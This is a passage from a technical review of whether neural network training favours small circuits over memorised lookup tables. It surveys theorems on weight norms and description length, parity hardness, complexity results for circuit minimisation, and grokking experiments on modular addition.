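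A short program can still contain a table of answers. A random function of 20 bits has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, so the stored program in the example could simply be the list of answers. The theorem supports the idea that small weights remove redundancy, but a low norm does not make a network systematic if the task has no pattern to learn.

Musat draws two further conclusions. One is that minimising the usual training loss plus a penalty on the weights is a near-optimal form of compression, in the limit of very complex tasks. This requires a penalty of the right strength, which depends on the length of the best compressed description of the data, and no general method can compute that length. The other is a bound on generalisation. Let S be the sum in the theorem, with δ = 1. If a network fits n random examples perfectly, then with probability 1 − q its error rate on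 new inputs is below

(S · log₂ S + C · S + ln(1/q)) / n

With S = 50,000 and 100 million examples, the first term is about 0.8%. The paper does not work out the constant C, so we can't calculate the full bound, but the bound doesn't depend on the total number of weights.

The result is still a preprint. Musat reports using language-model tools extensively to construct the proofs, and checking what the tools proposed. An older line of work supports the general picture, though it measures networks by size instead of by their weights. *Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* proves that networks with floating-point numbers and unlimited running time can be translated into sets of Boolean rules and back, with at most a polynomial change in size.

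### Two layers, where parity is a table

Depth also matters, as a much smaller kind of network shows. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks whose weights can take only a few values. These networks correspond one-to-one to formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are ORs of ANDs. For example, "x XOR y" becomes "(x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y)".

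Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), relates the length of a function's shortest DNF formula to the smallest weight norm of a network that computes it. He also finds that networks with random weights are exponentially more likely to compute functions with short formulas, and that weight decay strengthens this preference and improves performance on new inputs. So for these networks the link between small weights and small formulas is much tighter than in Jacot's theorem. However, Mingard trained the networks with a Monte Carlo algorithm, not with ordinary gradient descent.

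But a DNF formula is a very restricted type of circuit, and parity is a bad case for it. If one of the ANDs left out a bit, it would accept two inputs that differ only in that bit. Those inputs have opposite parity, so the formula would be wrong for one of them. Every AND therefore has to check all 20 bits, and so covers only one input. Half of the 2^20 inputs have odd parity, so the formula needs 524,288 ANDs.

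This is the lookup table from the first section. With only two layers of this kind, the table is the solution with the smallest weights, and no amount of weight decay could turn it into the 76-gate rule. Mingard's thesis discusses parity as a special case and has an appendix on why it generalises badly. Low weights favour whatever is compact for the architecture, which people may not see as simple.

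### Shortest descriptions

We could also look for the network with the shortest description in bits, instead of the one with the smallest weight norm. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) does this for feedforward networks. Its encoding can list a repeated stretch of weights once, along with the number of repetitions, so a program with a loop translates into a large network with a short description.

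If a short program generated the training data, the network with the shortest description that fits the data provably does well on new inputs. If the program has L statements and V variables, and no value in it exceeds B, the network's probability of error after n examples is at most on the order of L³V² ln B / n.

One example is checking whether a number is prime. For numbers up to N, a network trained on n examples, without being told what a prime is, makes an error with probability on the order of ln N / n. About 8% of the numbers up to a million are prime, so a network that always answers "no" is right 92% of the time. According to the theorem, n has to be well above (ln N)², which is about 190 here, for a network to do much better than that.

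The program behind this example multiplies every pair of numbers up to the input and checks whether any product equals the input. For an input near a million, there are about a trillion pairs. A feedforward network has no loops, so the one that imitates this program is gigantic even though its description is short. The theorem therefore favours networks with short descriptions, even when their circuits are large.

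Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, treat transformers similarly. They measure the total number of bits needed to describe a network and then to describe the data using the network. The number of bits for the network depends on the code, and a poor code can make a simple network look complicated. They prove that, as transformers grow, some codes for them compress any dataset as well as any other code, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the data.

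Their proof, like Musat's, uses a network that stores a program and interprets it. The program is stored in a row of adjustable inputs that come before the real input, and the remaining weights act as a universal machine. If the layers don't share the same weights, the bound on the description length grows with the number of layers, because it has to cover each layer separately.

Shaw and colleagues guarantee that the excess over the best description stays below a constant, while Musat guarantees only that a ratio approaches 1, which allows the excess to keep growing. But Musat's penalty is close to the weight decay that developers already use, whereas Shaw and colleagues' method would need a new training objective.

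### Best networks, trained networks and random ones

All of these theorems are about either the best possible network or one constructed by a mathematician. Jacot leaves gradient descent to future work, and Musat lists the lack of any result about training as a limitation.

An experiment by Shaw and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. They turned their theory into an objective that gradient descent can optimize, and tried it on parity. They trained transformers on a set of bit strings and tested them on longer ones. For comparison, they also built a solution by hand and used it as the starting point for a third network.

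| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Not applicable | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective worked as intended, since it rated the hand-built network as far simpler, and that network generalised perfectly. But training from random weights ended with a description more than 3,000 times as long, and accuracy on longer strings was only a little better than guessing. The same thing happened with a small two-layer network that only had to copy its input. Shaw and colleagues traced part of that failure to the code for the weights, which had settled on one broad cluster of values instead of several narrow ones. Other training methods might avoid this, but in these runs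 a proof about the minimum did not show where training would end.

Perhaps training doesn't have to find the minimum. If most random settings of the weights computed simple functions, a network might end up with one just because such functions are common. The experiments on seven-bit functions in the previous section fit this idea. Musat looked for a similar effect in looped transformers and got a partial negative result.

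Suppose we draw all the weights independently from the same distribution and let the network grow. If the average number of non-zero weights increases without limit, the chance of getting a network with small weights falls to zero. If the average levels off, the few non-zero weights are scattered over an enormous network and almost never connect into anything that works, so nearly all such networks produce no output. In both cases, small networks that do something useful are vanishingly rare.

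Musat also considered giving each function a probability that falls exponentially with its smallest weight norm. This fails because, for functions with complexity K, the norm grows only as K/log K while the number of functions grows roughly as 2^K, so the probabilities would add up to infinity. Random networks with many non-zero weights may still favour functions with short programs, since a network with large weights can compute a simple function. Musat did not investigate that case.

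## Whether gradient descent finds the smallest circuit

An attractor is a set of weight settings that training moves toward from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. People who call small circuits an attractor may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

- *The best-scoring weights form a small circuit.* This is a claim about the training objective, so a proof about its minimum is enough, as in the theorems of Jacot and Musat. It depends on some penalty on the weights. A loss that counts only errors gives a table and a rule the same score if neither makes any.
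- *Training usually ends at a small circuit.* To test this, researchers need many runs from different random starts, on a task whose smallest circuit they know, and a way to measure the size of what each run produced.
- *Training keeps shrinking the circuit after the network has fitted its data.* Here they need repeated measurements within a single run. Better still, they could add a redundant part to a trained network and see whether further training removes it.

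The first claim can be true while the second is false. Shaw and colleagues' hand-built parity network scored far better on their objective than any network that training found from random weights. A run could also end at a small circuit without any shrinking, just because it started near one.

### Functions that take up most of the space

The main argument that training usually ends somewhere simple is about volume. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and their co-authors have developed it since 2018. Suppose that, instead of training a network, we draw random weights again and again and keep the first network that fits all the training examples, S. For any function f that fits them, the chance of ending up with f is

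P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

P(f) is the function's share of weight settings, and P(S) is the combined share of all the functions that fit. Simple functions tend to have much larger shares, so this blind search would probably return a simple one. The argument also requires that SGD pick functions in roughly the same proportions as the blind search. Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found this approximately true for many datasets and types of network, and they found the same for functions of seven bits.

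Mingard and colleagues' training experiment, published in a journal in 2025, used the same kind of ten-layer network. For each of three target functions, they trained networks from 1,000 random starts. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it got them all right, then had to predict the answers for the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training answers, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the rest.

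The most common function was typically simpler than the target when starting weights came from the usual range, but typically more complex when they were spread eight times as widely. Even with the wider range, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average one, but complex functions were numerous enough to outweigh this advantage, and SGD did not compensate.

That last result is some evidence against the idea that simple solutions are attractors, because the data and the training method were the same in both cases and the simplicity came largely from where training started. The problem may be rare in practice, though. Units that replace negative totals with zero are more common than the tanh units used here, and in networks that use them, the bias barely changed when the range did.

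The experiment also stopped each run as soon as the network had fitted its data, so it doesn't show whether training goes on simplifying afterwards. It measured how compressible the function was, not how many gates the network used, so it would not have detected a leftover table of memorised answers.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved where the bias comes from in the simplest kind of network, a single unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. If the random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, the number of inputs for which the unit outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1, where n is the number of input bits. With seven bits, each of these 128 numbers has a probability of 1/128. Only one function never outputs 1, so it has the full probability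 of 1/128. Seven of the functions that the unit can compute output 1 exactly once, and they share a probability of 1/128. Far more functions output 1 for half of the inputs, and they also share 1/128.

Lopsided functions like these have short formulas. A function of seven bits that outputs 1 for only one input needs fewer than 14 ANDs and ORs, while the corresponding upper bound for a function that outputs 1 for half of its inputs is 896. Adding layers strengthens the preference for lopsided functions, at least in the limit of very wide networks. But this bias doesn't favor every function with a small circuit. Seven-bit parity takes only 24 gates, but the bias doesn't favor it because it outputs 1 for exactly half of its inputs.

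### Flat basins

According to a local version of the volume argument, SGD should be more likely to end up at a solution if the loss stays low across a wide, flat region around it. Some alignment researchers expected small circuits to have the flattest regions around them.

One of them, Hebbar (2022), examined the idea in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*. Suppose a network has 20 weights and four training examples, each with one number as its answer. Fitting each example normally removes one direction in which the weights can move freely, leaving 16. More remain if two examples constrain the weights in the same way. Hebbar traces this overlap to information loss. When an early layer produces identical values for two inputs, all the later weights affect both answers equally.

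This gives some reason to link flatness with small circuits. The first gate of a parity chain outputs 0 for both 00 and 11, so later gates receive the same input in either case, whereas a lookup table has to keep all its inputs separate. However, in Hebbar's experiments, which used networks with about 20 weights and four examples, neither circuit complexity nor the number of free directions predicted well which solution training found. In further tests on tiny datasets, networks with more spare weights behaved more consistently from run to run, but no simple circuit modelled what they settled on.

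Hebbar called the results provisional and said they confused him. He has since dropped the exact form of his account for practical networks, though he thinks an approximate form could be saved. Networks this small are weak evidence about large ones. Still, the experiments are among the few that directly test for a link between circuit size and where training ends up, and they found none.

### Which circuits the gradients favour

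Volume says nothing about the order in which gradient descent finds things. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, has suggested that the gradients themselves favour general circuits, because more examples reinforce them. ("Circuit" here means network circuit.)

Suppose a network has to learn 1,000 examples. If it stores each answer separately, training strengthens each stored answer only once per pass through the data, when its own example comes up. In the meantime, weight decay and updates for the other 999 examples weaken it. Every example strengthens a circuit that handles all 1,000. By "general", Pope means only that a circuit covers many training examples, and it might still fail on new ones. If he is right, a few units should matter for more and more of the network's outputs as training goes on, and deleting them should do more and more damage. He offered this as an untested conjecture.

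One difficulty is that reinforcement fades as the network improves. Once the stored answers are nearly perfect, the loss is close to zero, and so are the gradients for both the stored answers and the general circuit. If the general circuit takes over after that, weight decay or noise probably causes much of the shift.

Another obstacle is that removing a working stored answer before its replacement is ready raises the loss. If both circuits are already in place, however, the network's output can be a mixture, a · (stored answers) + (1 − a) · (rule), and training can move a from 1 to 0 without raising the loss. This explains how a network might discard its stored answers once it has a rule, but not how it learns the rule.

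In *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023), Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery expect training to produce combinations of shallow circuits, even when a simpler circuit exists that can't be learned piece by piece. Their reason is that gradient descent is greedy, in that each step follows the direction in which the loss falls fastest at that moment. Once a network has a partial solution, adding to it is usually easier than starting again with a better one.

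We can illustrate why by treating each weight that has to be right as a coin flip, though gradient descent doesn't really guess. Finding a circuit with ten such weights takes about 1,000 tries. Finding two of these circuits takes about 2,000 if each lowers the loss without the other. Finding a single circuit with 15 weights that is useless until all of them are right takes about 33,000. So the search finds the pair first, even though it has 20 weights and the single circuit has only 15.

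Vaintrob and Panickssery tested the related prediction that a network with two ways to solve a task will learn both. Each of their images combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, and the two always had the same label. A network could have classified the images using either one alone, but it learned to use both, at similar rates.

A toy calculation shows that the second circuit is less redundant than it looks. Suppose each circuit is certain of the label for 90% of images and guesses among ten labels for the rest, and the two have trouble with mostly different images. One circuit alone has an average loss of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. With two circuits, both fail on only 1% of images, and the loss falls to about 0.023. As long as the second circuit lowers the loss tenfold, the gradients reinforce it, and moderate weight decay would not remove it.

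Their other experiment fits the greedy account less well. A network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) formed several circuits in sequence, but two or three often appeared together. Vaintrob and Panickssery point out that such groups should be rare if training simply made one easy gain after another. Both networks were small, so neither experiment can establish that large models are collections of shallow parts, though researchers have since found many shallow heuristics in language models.

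### Parity, where no partial answer helps

Parity is the extreme case of a circuit that training can't learn in pieces. In the version researchers usually study, the label is the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits, which the network has to identify. Suppose the subset contains ten of 20 bits and the network has found nine of them. The parity of those nine matches the label on exactly half of all inputs, because the missing bit is 1 half of the time, so the network is no more accurate than if it had found none.

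Gradient descent learns from averages over examples, and for parity these averages contain almost no information about which subset is correct. In Michael Kearns's framework for algorithms that use only such averages, the number of queries needed to learn the hardest parities grows exponentially with the number of bits. But other methods can solve the task easily, because each example gives an equation for the unknown subset. For 20 bits, Gaussian elimination (the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations) needs only a little over 20 examples.

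Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, measured how large a task small networks can learn in practice. Only half of the input bits in each task affected the answer, so a 16-bit task takes seven XORs, or 28 gates. A three-layer feedforward network and a small transformer each learned this task reliably from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. Both then predicted the answers for the remaining inputs perfectly, so they had learned the rule rather than memorized a table of answers. With ten times as many examples, the feedforward network learned a 22-bit task.

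The transformer sometimes performed worse with more data. The table gives its accuracy on training examples, then on new ones. "Longer training" means 1.25 steps per training example, so training uses each example about 320 times regardless of dataset size.

| Training examples | 18 bits, 10,000 steps | 18 bits, longer training | 22 bits, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% | 83% / 50% |
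| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% | 82% / 51% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 79% / 61% | 90% / 60% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 88% / 60% |
| 240,000 | Not run | 100% / 100% | 77% / 70% |

In the first column, the transformer fails in two ways. With 2,400 examples, it memorised the answers and learned nothing general. With 80,000, it could not memorise them within 10,000 steps and had not found the rule either. With ten times as many steps, it found the rule at 18 bits, where the rule takes 32 gates. At 22 bits the rule takes 40 gates, and the transformer had not found it reliably even after 300,000 steps. Paren describes this as a limit on training speed, not on what the network could eventually learn.

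The experiments used the Adam optimiser instead of plain SGD, because SGD is known to do badly on parity. The comparison between the transformer and the feedforward network is rough, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and was the only one trained with weight decay.

How long a rule takes to learn evidently depends on more than its number of gates. In 2022, Barak and co-authors showed that standard networks can learn parities of a few bits hidden among many, but the number of training steps grows as a power of the input length, and the exponent rises with the number of relevant bits. The loss hardly changes for most of training and then drops suddenly, although the relevant signal builds up in the weights before the drop. Abbe and co-authors found that, in two-layer networks, SGD can efficiently learn functions of a few bits if those functions, unlike parity, have a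 "staircase" structure, in which simpler parts provide steps toward the harder ones.

### The Minimum Circuit Size Problem

We know parity's smallest circuit from a proof specific to parity. For other functions, the general problem is the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP): given a function's full table of values and a number s, decide whether a circuit of at most s gates computes it. If gradient descent always found the smallest circuit in reasonable time, we could solve MCSP by training a network on the table and counting the gates. So if MCSP is hard, no efficient training method can always find the smallest circuit.

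A computer can quickly check a proposed circuit against the table, so MCSP is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) explain in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* that MCSP has no efficient algorithm if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on them, so most researchers believe they exist.

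Nobody has proved that MCSP is NP-hard, though. If it is, an efficient algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. Leonid Levin reportedly delayed his founding paper on NP-completeness in the early 1970s because he hoped to include a proof that MCSP is NP-hard. In 2025, Hirahara and Ilango proved that a version of MCSP is NP-hard if several strong assumptions hold. Carmosino and colleagues explored a possible route to a proof through a related problem about extending circuits, but that problem turned out to be easy for parity.

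NP-hardness has been easier to prove for variants of MCSP. Ilango, Loff and Oliveira (2020), in *NP-Hardness of Circuit Minimization for Multi-Output Functions*, proved that the problem is NP-hard for functions with several output bits. They also considered a version closer to machine learning, in which the circuit has to give the right answers only on a list of examples. That version is also NP-hard.

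Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, strengthened this result. In his version, the input is a full-length table with some answers left blank. Even a rough answer is NP-hard to get. The task is to tell apart tables that some circuit of a given size fits perfectly from tables for which even somewhat larger circuits do barely better than guessing. ("Somewhat larger" means a factor that grows slowly with the length of the table.)

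He also proved that a learner can fit all its training data and still have no efficient way to find the shortest program that fits. The labels in his proof come from a parity of some of the input bits, so Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that fits every example. But deciding whether a much shorter program would also fit them is NP-hard.

Work by Goldberg and colleagues suggests that even when a small circuit exists, a larger one may be hard to find. They consider the problem of deciding, from examples that cover every possible input, whether a small circuit fits them or whether even a vastly larger one could do hardly better than guessing. This problem is NP-hard if two plausible conjectures are true, one about cryptography and one about the lengths of logical proofs. Jacot's convexity result doesn't get around these obstacles, since it describes a set of functions but provides no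 efficient way to search it.

However, the NP-hardness results are mostly about large circuits. In Hirahara's theorem about tables with blanks, the number of gates grows exponentially with the number of input bits, and he notes that this is unavoidable unless NP problems are much easier than people think. *Simple general magnification of circuit lower bounds* (2025) explains a related obstacle for full tables. Few functions have small circuits. By Jacot's count, at most about 2^1,070 of the 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 bits have a circuit of 76 gates or fewer. A problem whose answer is so rarely "yes" can't be NP-hard unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. It can still be hard in practice, since nobody could try 2^1,070 circuits one by one.

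### Is natural data easier?

All of this is about worst cases. A defender of the small-circuit argument can reply that gradient descent only has to find small circuits for tasks people care about, such as language and images, and that these tasks are not worst cases.

This is partly right. Parity is hard for gradient descent largely because the inputs are uniformly random, and Daniely and Malach showed in 2020 that networks can learn parities with gradient descent when the inputs are distributed unevenly. Suppose that each bit is 1 only 10% of the time. Then the parity of nine of the ten bits that count gives the right label on 90% of inputs, instead of 50%, so a partial answer helps, even though the rule and its circuit are the same. Real data is full of such unevenness, and large networks clearly learn useful rules from it.

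But hardness extends beyond a few contrived functions. According to Ilango and colleagues, learning circuits from random examples is equivalent to an average-case version of the partial problem: telling labels produced by a small circuit from coin flips. With a typical key, a good cipher is a small circuit whose output looks like coin flips to anyone without the key. Allender, Cheraghchi and colleagues (2021), in *One-way Functions and Partial MCSP*, connect the average-case difficulty of another version of the problem to one-way functions. People seldom train networks to break ciphers, so the reply still works, but it has to appeal to the particular structure of natural tasks, not just to their being typical.

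The reply also removes an objection without supplying evidence that training finds the smallest circuit. Natural data could make a good solution easy to find even if that solution isn't the smallest. The features that make natural data easier may even work against small circuits. Gradient descent does well when partial answers lower the loss, but Vaintrob and Panickssery expect it to accumulate shallow parts under those same conditions.

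An experiment by Paren shows this happening. Each input contained five weak clues, short parities that matched the label only 60% of the time, and one strong clue, a longer parity that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both types of network fitted about 99.9% of the training data. Yet they generally failed to use the strong clue once it was ten bits long, though both had learned a 16-bit parity from the same number of examples when it was the only clue. They could use a longer strong clue only when the weak clues were as short as two bits, and even then they failed at 14 bits. The networks relied on weak clues and memorised answers, even though a ten-bit strong clue takes 16 gates to compute and would have fitted every example.

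This is good evidence against the claim that training usually ends at the smallest circuit, at least for small networks on artificial data. It doesn't show whether the circuits would have kept shrinking, because Paren stopped training each network once it got 99.99% of its training examples right. With more time and more weight decay, some of these networks might have replaced their memorised answers with the 16-gate rule.

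Nobody can yet run the same comparison for natural tasks, because it requires knowing the smallest circuit, or at least having a proof that no circuit below some size can do the task. Such proofs are very hard to find. For explicit functions, the general lower bounds that complexity theorists have proved are only proportional to the number of input bits. If a network trained on translation did reach the smallest possible circuit, researchers would have no known way to confirm it. They can, however, measure whether a network gets simpler during training.

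## When a network replaces a memorised table with a rule

Grokking, the delayed jump from memorised answers to a general rule, is the best-documented case of a network getting simpler after it has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and co-authors reported it in a 2021 workshop paper on small arithmetic tasks.

Researchers have studied one such task, addition modulo 113, closely enough to say what the network was doing before and after the change. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then wrap around, so 100 + 30 gives 17.

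### The table and the rule

A full lookup table of the possible sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4.

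The rule that it eventually learned works like a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. Turning the dial by a marks and then by b marks gives the sum, and the wrap-around takes care of itself, because 113 marks make a full turn. The network does this with coordinates:

1. It looks up a position on a circle for each number, in the form cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
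2. It multiplies these to get the position of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

3. It gives every possible answer c a score, which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

4. It does the same for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

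The last step is necessary because a single frequency can score a wrong answer almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 about 1.4.

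This rule still contains a table. The network stores ten coordinates for each of the 113 numbers and ten for each possible answer, about 2,260 values in total, and never calculates a cosine. The commenter on Ngo's essay expected to find this kind of precomputation in a minimal solution. The table is smaller than the memorised one because it has one row per number instead of one per pair.

The trigonometric rule is also not the smallest Boolean circuit for adding modulo 113. If the numbers were given in binary, an ordinary adder that subtracts 113 whenever the sum is 113 or more would need on the order of a hundred gates, fewer than a single floating-point multiplication needs. The rule is compact only for a network that computes with weights and multiplications.

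Nanda and colleagues checked their account by editing the network's outputs. Deleting any of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The trained network therefore still contained some useless remnants, but they did very little harm because the loss was already below one millionth.

### What happens during the delay

Weight decay in this experiment shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step, which would halve an unused weight about every 700 steps. Each step used the whole training set, so a step was also an epoch (one pass through the data).

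Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final rule, they could measure the rule and the table separately at earlier stages of training. For the *restricted loss*, they kept only the five frequencies in the output, so a low value means the rule works without the table. For the *excluded loss*, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training examples, so a low value means the table works without the rule.

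| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new sums | Restricted loss (rule alone) | Excluded loss (table alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The rule therefore grew gradually for thousands of epochs while accuracy on new sums hardly changed. Accuracy jumped only during cleanup, when the remains of the table stopped interfering. The sum of the squared weights fell throughout circuit formation and faster during cleanup, which fits the idea that weight decay drove both. Four other runs from different random starts went through the same phases, though the later phases began at different times.

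The delay depends on the amount of data. The networks generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more of the sums, but had not generalised after 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20%.

### Why the rule wins, and when

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the change results from competition between circuits under weight decay. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by raising the scores of the right answers, which makes it more confident. Higher scores require larger weights, but weight decay shrinks them. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm. When two circuits give the same answers on the training data, weight decay favours the more efficient one.

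On this account, grokking happens only when the rule is more efficient than the memorised table but slower to learn. In a simple simulation, the simulated network generalised without delay when the rule and the table were equally quick to learn, and it never generalised when the rule was less efficient than the table.

Whether the rule is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Every new example means another answer to store, while the rule already covers it. Varma and colleagues don't give a formula for the point where the two are equal, but a simple one shows the idea. Suppose that, for a given score, each stored answer adds m to the sum of the squared weights, and that the rule costs g in total. With D training examples, the table costs m · D, so the two costs are equal at

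D_crit = g / m

If this critical amount of data is 1,000 examples, the rule incurs the same weight-decay penalty as 1,000 stored answers. With 3,830 examples, the table's penalty is nearly four times the rule's, and with 500 it is half. The strength of weight decay multiplies both penalties, so it doesn't change their ratio. Stronger decay should therefore change how long the network takes to settle, but not whether it settles on the table or the rule.

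To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on so much data that they relied almost entirely on the rule. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach a given score, while the norm of the networks using the rule stayed the same. The norm needed for a given score also varied a lot between random starts.

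One of Nanda and colleagues' results looks like a counterexample. For addition modulo 53, with about 840 training sums, their networks never generalised under the usual weight decay but did when it was five times as strong. The networks that failed may have needed more training. Varma and colleagues trained some of their networks for tens of millions of epochs, and the delay before generalisation grows extremely fast as the dataset shrinks. A training run of normal length may therefore end before the network has switched to a rule, even when the rule is more efficient.

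### Going back to the table

If training favours the more efficient circuit, it should be possible to reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned all 12,769 sums and continued training them on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. They call this "ungrokking". As predicted, accuracy fell sharply below a certain subset size, and that size was almost the same whatever the strength of weight decay. The same happened to networks trained on many of nine other tasks.

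Ungrokking is strong evidence for the efficiency account, because few other theories predict it. But it also counts against a simple version of the small-circuit argument. These networks had learned a correct, general rule, and training replaced it with a memorised table because the table had become the more efficient way to fit the remaining data. Training favours the rule only while there is enough data to make it more efficient than the table.

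Close to the critical amount of training data, the two circuits can coexist. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six ended with middling accuracy on new sums, a result the team calls "semi-grokking", and many others passed through that stage. One network, trained on 1,532 sums, reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its weight norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%, perhaps because training had found a more efficient version of the rule.

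A network's starting weights also affect the result. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that already had the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. On small datasets, networks that started with the rule always ended with a lower training loss than those with random starts. The random starts therefore led to worse solutions even as measured by the training objective, much as they did in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

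They also prove a theorem about whether the less efficient circuit disappears completely at the best possible setting. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ, and that the circuits agree on the training data. If κ is at least 2, only the most efficient circuit survives. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps a share, with a strength proportional to

P^(−2κ/(2 − κ))

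where P is the norm that the circuit needs for a standard output. With κ = 1.2 and a table that needs twice the norm of the rule, the rule is eight times as strong, but the table still supplies a ninth of the output. The reason is that, for small κ, the penalty on a circuit grows faster than its output, so a small contribution from a second circuit costs very little. In a plain network without constants, κ equals the number of layers, so two layers are enough for the rule to take over completely. Transformers don't scale so neatly.

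### Sliding along the settings that fit

In the efficiency account, the table and the rule are two finished parts that training can strengthen or weaken. Since 2025, theorists have described how the weights themselves change.

A large network can usually fit its data with many different weight settings, which form a connected surface in the space of all settings. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, 2025) proved that training with very weak weight decay has two stages. First, the weights move almost as they would without decay, until they reach the surface. Then they move slowly along it in whichever direction reduces the sum of their squares fastest. The second stage takes time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so halving the decay doubles the length of this stage.

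Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proved a similar result and illustrated it with a network that has only two weights. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights reached about (0, 2) within ten steps. Over the next few hundred steps, they moved to (1, 1), where the sum of their squares is 2 instead of 4 and the network can add any two numbers.

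On a different task, weight decay could have made the toy network worse. Suppose the intended task had been to double the second number. The same training example would fit, and the network would have been right at (0, 2), but weight decay would then have moved it away from the correct rule. Boursier and colleagues point out that their theorem concerns only optimisation and does not imply any improvement on new data. Improvement depends on the task having a correct rule with a low norm.

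Their theorem also excludes classification networks that can separate their training examples perfectly, because the weights of such networks would grow forever without decay. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied was a classifier, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the most famous case. Musat did test the prediction on modular addition, using small two-layer networks trained with squared error. The weight updates matched the predicted direction most closely while the networks were grokking.

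Together, the two theorems are the best support so far for the claim that training keeps shrinking a network after it fits its data. They don't show that training reaches the smallest solution, because it can stop at a local minimum, and Musat's theorem about program length applies only to the global minimum.

### Why the table comes first

Neither theorem explains why memorising is so quick. Dmitry Vaintrob attributes this to the table consisting of many small parts. He defines a circuit's efficiency as the amount it lowers the loss divided by its complexity, which is roughly the inverse of a local learning coefficient. Varma and colleagues measure efficiency by weight norm instead.

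A single stored answer is simple but helps with only one sum. If a rule is 500 times as complex but helps with all 12,769 sums, it is about 25 times as efficient. But training tends to find simple circuits first, and it can easily find thousands of stored answers.

If Vaintrob's picture is right, gradually adding noise to a trained network should destroy the least efficient circuits first. The stored answers should therefore disappear first, just as they should appear first in training. He reports seeing this pattern in his experiments with Nina Panickssery on modular addition.

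He calls the picture a cartoon. It can't generally predict the order in which a network learns things, because it leaves out whether some parts of a task provide steps toward others, as they do in staircase functions but not in parity.

### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues' explanation depends on weight decay, which they consider its biggest limitation because other researchers, including Power and co-authors, have observed grokking without weight decay. But Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar pressure, and showed no sign of forming the rule.

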